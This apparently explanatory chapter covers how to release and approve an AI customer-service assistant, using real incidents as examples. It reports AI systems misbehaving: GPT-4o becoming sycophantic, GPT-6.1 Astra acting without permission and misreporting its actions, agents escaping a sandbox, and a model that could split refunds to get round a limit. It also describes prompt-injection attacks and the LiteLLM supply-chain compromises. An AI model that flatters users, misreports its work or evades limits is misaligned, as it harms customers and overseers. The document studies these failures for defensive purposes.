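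After that, the retailer sends the new version's answers to 1% of customers (a canary release), then to 10%, then half, then everyone. It picks the 1% at random and keeps each customer on one version, so that the same version handles a complaint from start to finish. While the new version is deployed only to the first group, the retailer monitors it live to help decide whether to release it to the rest.

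| Step | A failure it can catch | A failure it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions | The live system differs from the tested one | A fault in the tested version itself |
| Review | The refund limit has gained a zero | A change in the model's behaviour |
| Automated tests and gate | The new model obeys a hidden line that the old one ignored | An attack that nobody put in the tests |
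| Copied traffic | The model misreads a form that a courier introduced last week | Customers misunderstand the replies |
| Small share of customers | Customers keep writing back because the first reply was unclear | A rare fault |
| Expansion | The payment service can't keep up, or one complaint in 10,000 goes wrong | A backdoor whose trigger hasn't appeared |

Releasing a new version to a small share of traffic limits harm only if somebody notices the fault. Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 messages a day and the new version mishandles one in 1,000. It would mishandle 100 a day at full release and one a day at 1%. If staff find the fault in three days either way, the smaller release reduces the damage from 300 messages to three. But if they notice only after 20 affected customers have complained, that takes at least 20 days at 1% and about five hours at full release, and the damage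 is the same. Thieves may also stay away during the trial, so a week without problems at 1% mainly shows how the new version handles honest customers.

If something goes wrong, staff can switch everyone back to the old version, as long as the supplier still offers the old model. Rolling back doesn't recover refunds the assistant has already paid, and it reopens any security hole the new version had closed.

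#### What to measure during a trial

Alerts should cover unusually low figures as well as high ones. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM made us accidentally make our product free for a week* describes a routine update of the LiteLLM gateway that stopped the company from billing its users for six and a half days in June 2026. FutureSearch had many alerts for runaway spending but none for spending that fell to zero, and an engineer noticed the problem by accident. The retailer could set an alert for days with hardly any refunds.

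Some faults raise costs without making any answers wrong. LiteLLM reports that two of its versions broke caching in July for users of the coding agent Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock. For the customers who complained, the share of requests that used the cache fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending doubled or tripled.

Other faults appear only when two things go wrong together. In September, a customer's LiteLLM servers repeatedly ran out of memory because a model provider kept failing while Redis, a program that holds temporary data, was unreachable. A trial at 1% on an ordinary day would have missed this, so engineers need to deliberately cause such failures before release.

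### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI already had several of these steps in place in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The update had made the model *sycophantic*. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

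The results of OpenAI's stored tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered misuse by malicious users, so a model that flattered well-meaning users could pass. In an A/B test, which gives some users the old version and others the new one, the small group with the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check, and OpenAI had no launch test for it.

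The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. It relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which training had just rewarded, so a flattering model would do well in both training and the test. OpenAI launched the model on the strength of positive results despite a few testers' unease, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, which left little time to learn from the first users before everyone else had the update. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The retailer could similarly lower the refund limit while its engineers restore the old version.

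OpenAI then committed to treating behaviour such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It didn't specify how strong testers' doubts must be to block a launch, so it could still face the same choice between those doubts and good A/B results.

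### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, before any customer had the model. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that in internal tests the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations.

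The model had improved in another respect by becoming less likely to give up on difficult tasks. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the trade-off between the two. Persistence would be a mixed benefit in the refund assistant too. If the refund tool rejects a request for £300, a persistent model might try three requests for £100 each.

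OpenAI had no test for the fault in GPT-4o and overrode the people who sensed it. Tests did detect the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI acted on the results even though delay was costly. That suggests a stronger release check, but the press accounts give no scores, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI would have stopped a slightly better one.

If each version only has to be nearly as safe as the one before it, small declines can add up, so a release gate also needs some fixed limits. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor, was itself more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations.

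The September reports gave no new release date for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's later security figures are for a different model, GPT-6 Sol, so they don't show whether the company has fixed Astra's faults.

### How attackers took over LiteLLM's releases

Whoever controls a project's release process can send software to all its users. Attackers did this to LiteLLM in March and October 2026, by different routes.

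#### March: a security scanner that could read the keys

The March attack began with Trivy, the security scanner LiteLLM used. In late February an attacker stole an access token from Trivy's build process. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, started replacing its credentials but didn't replace them all at once, and later acknowledged that attackers might have seen the new ones. On 19 March attackers used credentials that still worked to point 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's GitHub plug-in at malicious code, according to Trend Micro. A project that specified the plug-in by one of those labels would have received the malicious code, while a project that specified the exact commit wouldn't.

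LiteLLM hadn't specified which version of Trivy to use. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, give two further causes in *Security Townhall Updates*: all the build steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived passwords for publishing releases. They believe the compromised scanner read the passwords during a scan. BoostSecurity Labs cautions in *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* that the exact route of the theft is unconfirmed.

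The attackers then uploaded two versions straight to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's build process. The malware collected environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and keys to remote machines, encrypted them, and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock analysed 153 gigabytes of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains.

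FutureSearch, the first to report the packages to PyPI, also reported them on LiteLLM's public GitHub page. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (FutureSearch, 2026) says that the owner's account closed the GitHub report as "not planned" and that hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. A project's own page may therefore be a poor place to look for warnings during an attack.

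#### October: LiteLLM's own pipeline signs malware

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists isolated environments, separate repositories for testing and publishing, signed Docker images, and publishing without long-lived credentials. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, could publish.

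The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) relays LiteLLM's analysis of what went wrong, and IT-Administrator adds details of the final steps:

1. On 27 May somebody put a file containing the master key to an experimental LiteLLM service in a public repository. The team noticed and flagged the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.
2. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the service. There he found a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner, which gave access to all its repositories.
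3. He used this access to run build jobs that revealed similar tokens for two engineers.
4. On 21 October he switched off the protection on the release code and made the pipeline fetch its source from "Berri-AI", a copy, instead of the genuine "BerriAI".
5. He approved the release with a second person's token and deleted the logs with a third.

The rule about the office laptop might have stopped the attacker, but LiteLLM had relaxed it earlier that week so that two engineers could deliver daily fixes. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release, so someone with three people's tokens could do both alone.

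Early reports traced the tokens to log files on an exposed internal server. LiteLLM has since said that some of its first statements were wrong and that its later analysis is authoritative.

LiteLLM's pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version, 1.107.0, which was downloaded from PyPI about 49,000 times in under two hours. Docker users who pulled the "latest" or "main-stable" tag got it too. Like the Agent Framework stealer, the malware ran whenever Python started. It stole cloud credentials, developer credentials and saved browser logins, and tried to copy the provider keys stored in LiteLLM's database. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

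#### What would have limited the damage

| Practice | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier cancels every exposed credential | Could have kept attackers out of Trivy | Would have shut out the leaked master key |
| Publisher isolates build steps and uses short-lived credentials | The scanner would have found no publishing password | Already in place, and the attacker used the pipeline itself |
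| User checks the signature | LiteLLM only began signing its Docker images afterwards | Passes, because the pipeline signed the malware |
| User compares the package with the public source | No matching release on GitHub | Contents differ, because the official source was clean |
| User fixes exact versions and waits three days | Avoids both versions | Avoids the version |

The last practice is the easiest for the retailer, but few projects followed it. Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's analysis of 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM in March. The version rules in 88% of them would have let the malware in.

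As with imported models, the retailer should also test software updates on a machine without live keys. Rolling back an update doesn't stop a thief from using keys already stolen, so anyone who installed version 1.107.0 has to replace every credential on the machine. LiteLLM advises deleting the malicious files before running pip, the usual tool for removing Python packages, because pip starts Python, which sets off the malware again.

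### When the supplier changes the model

The retailer decides when to update LiteLLM, but a supplier may replace a hosted model without asking. The replacement is a new release for the retailer, even if the supplier tested the model thoroughly for other uses. OpenAI assessed the GPT-4o update for people chatting with ChatGPT, but a model that agrees more readily with its users might also accept more doubtful refund claims. OpenAI didn't announce that update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later acknowledged that its release notes had explained too little.

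The best-known evidence of such changes is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, a 2023 study in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the study's first edition, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime", without being able to recognise one. They found that the March version mostly guessed "prime" and the June version mostly guessed the opposite. After the researchers added numbers that weren't prime, the scores were 84% for March and 51% for June, which are the figures Cesarano and Monperrus cite.

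The original prime-number test is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 became less capable, but good evidence that its behaviour changed. Such a change can break an application. In the same study, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. The retailer's orchestration code could similarly reject a correct refund request because of a few extra characters.

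A helpful supplier describes what has changed in enough detail for customers to plan their tests. The release notes for LiteLLM 1.84.0 list every change since the trial version, so anyone who tested that version knows what to retest. A model developer can't offer such a complete list, because further training can affect behaviour that nobody meant to change.

### Fixed versions and late fixes

Staying on one version can leave a system exposed to flaws discovered later. In March LiteLLM advised users to avoid malware by staying on version 1.82.6 or earlier, or by moving to a later version once it had been verified. It then disclosed that versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had a flaw that could let an attacker insert database commands while the gateway was checking an API key. Anyone who had moved to 1.82.6 and stayed there was therefore running vulnerable software.

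A fix can also be left out of the version that cautious users choose. LiteLLM's engineers had a fix for the September memory fault on 3 September, but added it only to the next version. On 5 September they labelled the version without the fix "stable", and the customer's failures began on 7 September.

Fixing versions is still the better default, because otherwise outsiders decide when the retailer's system changes. But a named person should follow security notices and review the fixed versions regularly, perhaps monthly. The retailer also needs a faster route for urgent security updates. It could skip the test on copied traffic and go from the automated tests straight to 10% of customers, with the old version ready to restore. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, switching off the affected tool may be safer than waiting for the update or rushing it out.

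How much to test depends on what has changed:

| Change | Tests before release |
|---|---|
| New model, or the same model at a different precision | The full sequence |
| New tool, data source or permission | A new list of harmful actions, new attack scenarios, then the full sequence |
| Instructions or filter threshold | Past complaints, attack scenarios, then a small share of customers |
| Policy documents or embedding model | Complaints that depend on the affected passages, after rebuilding the index |
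| Software package | Automated tests on a machine without live keys |
| Lower refund limit | A check that the tool rejects anything larger |

Testing each change separately isn't always enough, since the parts of the GPT-4o update looked good until OpenAI combined them. The retailer should therefore run the full set of tests on the combined version before each release, and repeat them every few months even if nobody has proposed a change.

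## Who approves a release and who answers for it

After testing, someone still has to decide whether the refund assistant may go live. A version that passes its release gate can still cost the retailer money, because the gate rules out only the failures that the retailer decided in advance not to accept. Whoever approves the release accepts the risk of the other failures. A written approval records what that person knew at the time, so if the assistant later pays a thief, the retailer can tell whether it took that risk knowingly or overlooked it.

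### What an approval should record

The record for the refund assistant could fit on one page. The entries here are invented:

| Entry | Refund assistant, version 14 |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Answer signed-in customers' complaints about damaged goods, and refund up to £20 to the original card |
| Not approved for | Payments to new accounts; complaints about injuries |
| Evidence | No serious error in 1,000 past complaints. Testers broke 2 of 40 attack scenarios, with 15 attempts at each |
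| Known failures | Both successful attacks got a false claim accepted. The assistant also misreads some American dates |
| Residual risk | Up to about one wrong decision a week, and theft of up to £1,000 a day |
| Reviewed by | A security engineer from another team, who wanted a daily cap of £500 |
| Accepted by | The finance director, 7 December 2026 |
| Approval ends | 7 June 2027, or sooner if the model, tools or permissions change, the supplier withdraws the model, or false claims exceed £300 in a week |

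The intended use comes first because the evidence applies only to that use. Tests on complaints about broken kettles don't show how the assistant would answer a customer scalded by one.

The record gives the residual risk in errors and pounds, because readers could interpret a word like "low" very differently. By the rule of three, 1,000 trials without an error still allow for about one wrong decision in a week's 400 complaints. A thief who starts on a Friday could take £3,000 by the end of Sunday. The finance director can weigh those figures against the 47 hours of staff time the assistant saves each week.

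The reviewer's objection stays in the record even though the finance director overruled it. If thieves reach the £1,000 cap, the retailer will know that somebody proposed a lower one.

An approval also needs an end date, since attacks improve even when the assistant doesn't change. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven US schemes that enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power and health care. One arrangement they outline for AI would authorise developers to supply the federal government. An outside assessor would check each developer. The developer would have to renew its authorisation, which the government could suspend or revoke.

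Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes how Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence on what the models can do, the safeguards and how well they work, and the risk that remains. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk. These reports don't accompany every release, but Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

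Anthropic also has to report where its practice differed from what the previous report described. The retailer could do something similar when it renews an approval, by comparing its expected and actual losses.

### Why the launch team shouldn't be the only judge

The engineers who built an AI system know its weaknesses best, but they also gain most from a launch. That interest can affect the decision even if they are honest. When OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it gave more weight to good results from users than to the unease of a few expert testers.

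A reviewer from another team can judge whether the evidence supports the claims in the record, but somebody who answers for both the losses and the savings should decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. A security reviewer with the final say might be too cautious, since few people would blame the reviewer if customers waited longer for a refund.

Outside reviewers sometimes reach a different conclusion from the developer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of the August report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether it had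 done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted information.

On 10 November, five days after that review, Anthropic told US financial regulators that it had met the threshold in its policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. It based this on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A document published the day before the filing said that the company's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. An outsider who looked only at the newest model would have missed Anthropic's conclusion that it had met the threshold.

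At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends largely on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic requires a full external review only if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version omits important information, though the trust can ask for one at any time.

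A small retailer can't set up a trust, but somebody from accounts could review the record, or two engineering teams could review each other's releases. If the retailer pays an outside tester, the fee shouldn't depend on the result.

### Dividing responsibility among developer, platform and deployer

Each duty should fall to the organisation that can see and fix the problem. The developer controls the training data and the weights, so it should test the model, disclose known weaknesses and protect the weights from tampering. The platform should isolate customers from one another, patch the serving software, protect stored keys and run the model version it advertises. The retailer decides what the assistant is for, which tools it has and when it goes live.

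Many failures involve more than one party. If the seller's hidden line succeeds, for example, the developer could have trained a more resistant model, but the retailer could have prevented this theft with certainty, because it built the refund tool that accepted the seller's account number. If the platform had replaced the tested model with a compressed one that obeys hidden lines more often, it would share the blame, provided the retailer could prove the switch.

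Customers will usually seek compensation from the deployer, whoever caused the fault. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answers, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but a retailer would be unwise to rely on the same defence.

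Developers also pass duties to deployers through their terms of use. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings* reports that Anthropic's updated policy, due to take effect in November, requires high-risk uses of Claude in health, law and finance to involve a person with the authority to review and change the model's recommendations. Refunding a kettle probably doesn't count as a high-risk financial use, but the retailer should check before launch, because it could lose access to the model if it breaks the terms.

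### What a deployer can ask for in a contract

A contract can give the retailer some of the information it needs to approve a release. Each term should be specific, because a vague promise such as "reasonable notice" is of little use to staff who have to plan two weeks of tests.

| Term | What it should specify | What a small buyer can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | The exact model version, the safeguards that were on and the attempts allowed per scenario | The developer's published results, and the retailer's own 40 scenarios |
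| Notice of changes | 30 days with both versions available, covering filters and compression as well as new weights | A dated model version, and a few tests repeated every week |
| Incident reports | A deadline in hours, a named contact, and cover for breaches at the supplier's own suppliers | Public security notices, and alerts for unusual spending |
| Audit rights | Which records an independent auditor may see, and whether the auditor may publish a disagreement | A summary of an audit that the supplier commissioned for all its customers |

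The contract should also cover how the arrangement ends, including what happens if either company changes hands, as Cursor did.

Small buyers usually have to accept a supplier's standard terms. They rarely get a right to audit, a notice period they choose, or compensation above what they paid for the service. Suppliers have a practical reason to refuse audits, since a company with 100,000 business customers couldn't let each one send an inspector. But those customers could all read one good audit report, so a supplier's refusal to share even a summary is a reason to consider other suppliers.

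A contract also helps only after something has gone wrong. If the supplier fails to report a breach, the retailer may recover its fees months later, whereas the £1,000 daily cap limits the loss on the day it happens. A buyer with little bargaining power should therefore give the assistant fewer permissions.

### Laws that bear on a release

Laws can require disclosures that a small buyer couldn't negotiate. Most of the new duties fall on developers and sellers, and several don't yet apply.

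| Date | What applies | Who it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU AI Act rules for general-purpose models | Developers of those models |
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models |
| 11 September 2026 | EU Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited flaws | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models |
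| 2 December 2027 | EU AI Act rules for standalone high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of those systems |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties in the Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU |
| 2 August 2028 | EU AI Act rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Mainly the makers of those products |

#### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendments

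The amending law, which the law firm Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months from their original date of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law firm CMS says that standards and guidance were late and that national authorities had been slow to set up.

A table by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists systems that screen job applicants or score people for credit among high-risk systems. Providers of these systems will need a risk management system, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight and a formal assessment showing that the system complies with the Act.

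Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour, including by poisoning training data or tampering with models. Under Article 25, a company that supplies a model, tool or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

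The refund assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, so the retailer couldn't use Article 25 to demand anything. However, if the retailer adapted the assistant to screen job applicants, it would take on a provider's duties, which is another reason to write the intended use into the approval.

The rules for general-purpose models help the retailer more. Developers must give documentation to companies that build on their models, and developers of the most powerful models must also run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect those models from attack.

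#### The Cyber Resilience Act

This law applies to ordinary software as well as AI. It would cover a company that sold the retailer a packaged refund assistant, but not a retailer that built one for its own use. Since September, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product.

From December 2027, manufacturers must also provide security updates and generally disclose the flaws they fix. The makers of OpenCode patched a serious flaw quietly, which a commercial supplier could then no longer do. Manufacturers will also have to list the software in their products, but only the top-level dependencies are required, so the list could leave out LiteLLM if it was a dependency of another dependency.

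#### US state laws

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that it's unclear what counts as a violation.

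A fine for broken promises can also give a company a reason to promise less. Anthropic handles its duties under SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, which Stelling and colleagues consider less comprehensive than the Responsible Scaling Policy.

#### Voluntary standards

A supplier may say it follows a standard that no law requires. One such standard, ETSI's EN 304 223, was announced in January 2026. It builds on the UK's Code of Practice and sets out 13 security principles that cover an AI system from design to the end of its life. A retailer could make the standard binding on the supplier by citing it in their contract.

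US guidance is less complete. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, formerly "for Securing AI Systems", will select and adapt controls from the agency's general security catalogue for five uses of AI. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify) in January 2026. The refund assistant would come under the planned overlays for language-model assistants or single agents. As of 20 October 2026, NIST listed no draft of either, so a supplier can't yet claim to meet them.

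### Release conditions at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers still write the main release conditions for their own models that might cause a catastrophe. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier policy set capability levels and the safeguards each required, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't meet them. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace of development.

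Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which concern models past the AI research threshold:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every relevant competitor has strong safeguards.** It will delay until its own are at least as good, as far as it can tell.

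Neither applies if rivals are close behind and one of them has weak safeguards, which may well be the usual case. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, but it doesn't promise one. Anthropic is more likely to keep the commitment as now worded, but a competitor's poor safeguards can release it from that commitment.

OpenAI's framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. In the version Stelling and colleagues assessed in 2025, OpenAI commits to halt development if a model reaches a Critical threshold before adequate safeguards are in place. It doesn't say whether it would also withdraw models already in use. OpenAI describes possible safeguards for High models in some detail without firmly committing to them. Under the framework, OpenAI may also take competitors' practices into account.

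Both companies set a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's threshold is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is twice the normal rate of progress. If a normal year multiplies the effective resources behind a model by 9, a year at double the rate would multiply them by 81 (9 × 9). Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February and acknowledges that it has proved hard to define precisely.

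#### Safety cases before training continues

In 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before training continues. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues describe three common kinds of argument: the model can't cause the harm, safeguards would stop it if it tried, or it is unlikely to try.

The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, so a check at public release would have come too late, and an earlier one makes sense. But a safety case written in June might have relied on the sandbox, and the agents got out through a service that OpenAI itself had provided. A safety case is only as reliable as the search for such flaws, and the company that wants to continue training would normally write it.

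### How twelve safety frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored governance, and two more checked the results.

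| | Overall | Finding risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Median of the twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 51% | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% |

Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The last row shows the score a developer could achieve by copying its rivals' best practice on every criterion. The gap is widest in governance, where a company could borrow methods from other industries without waiting for new research.

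None of the twelve frameworks reviewed set a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, so an outsider can't tell whether a release met the company's conditions. Seven didn't mention internal audit, and only Anthropic documented a role similar to an executive risk officer's.

The scores are based on companies' documents, so they could be too low for a company that does more than it writes down and too high for one that breaks its promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had promised in its framework. A company can also earn credit for setting a threshold that is far too high. Other assessors rank the companies differently. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch both give Google DeepMind 20%, but SaferAI gives Meta 21% and AI Lab Watch gives it 5%. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

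The study's score for Anthropic is out of date because it is based on version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025. The February rewrite weakened the pause commitment and added Risk Reports, so the score might now be higher or lower.

### Does approval become paperwork?

One objection is that companies write approval documents to justify decisions they have already made. A condition in such a document does little to constrain a company that can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. The change to Anthropic's policy gives this objection some support. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by labs worthless.

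Some companies have held back models to their own disadvantage. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in internal tests. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the first stage of training its next one by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems.

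These cases show that developers do sometimes stop, but they are weaker evidence that the approval process made them stop. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic acted proactively, which suggests that its leaders chose to wait rather than that a written condition required it. The 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends, and a count of 18,000 issues doesn't show how serious they were.

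Mitch and colleagues found that security schemes in other industries work less well when verification or enforcement is weak. Frameworks that AI developers write for themselves are weak on both. As a remedy, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and give outside evaluators a place inside each company. But a developer that helps to write the law may also weaken it. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden significant parts of state law.

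The retailer could test its approval process once a year by having someone outside the launch team submit a version with a deliberate fault, such as a refund limit of £200 instead of £20. It could then check whether the reviewers stop that version before it reaches a customer.
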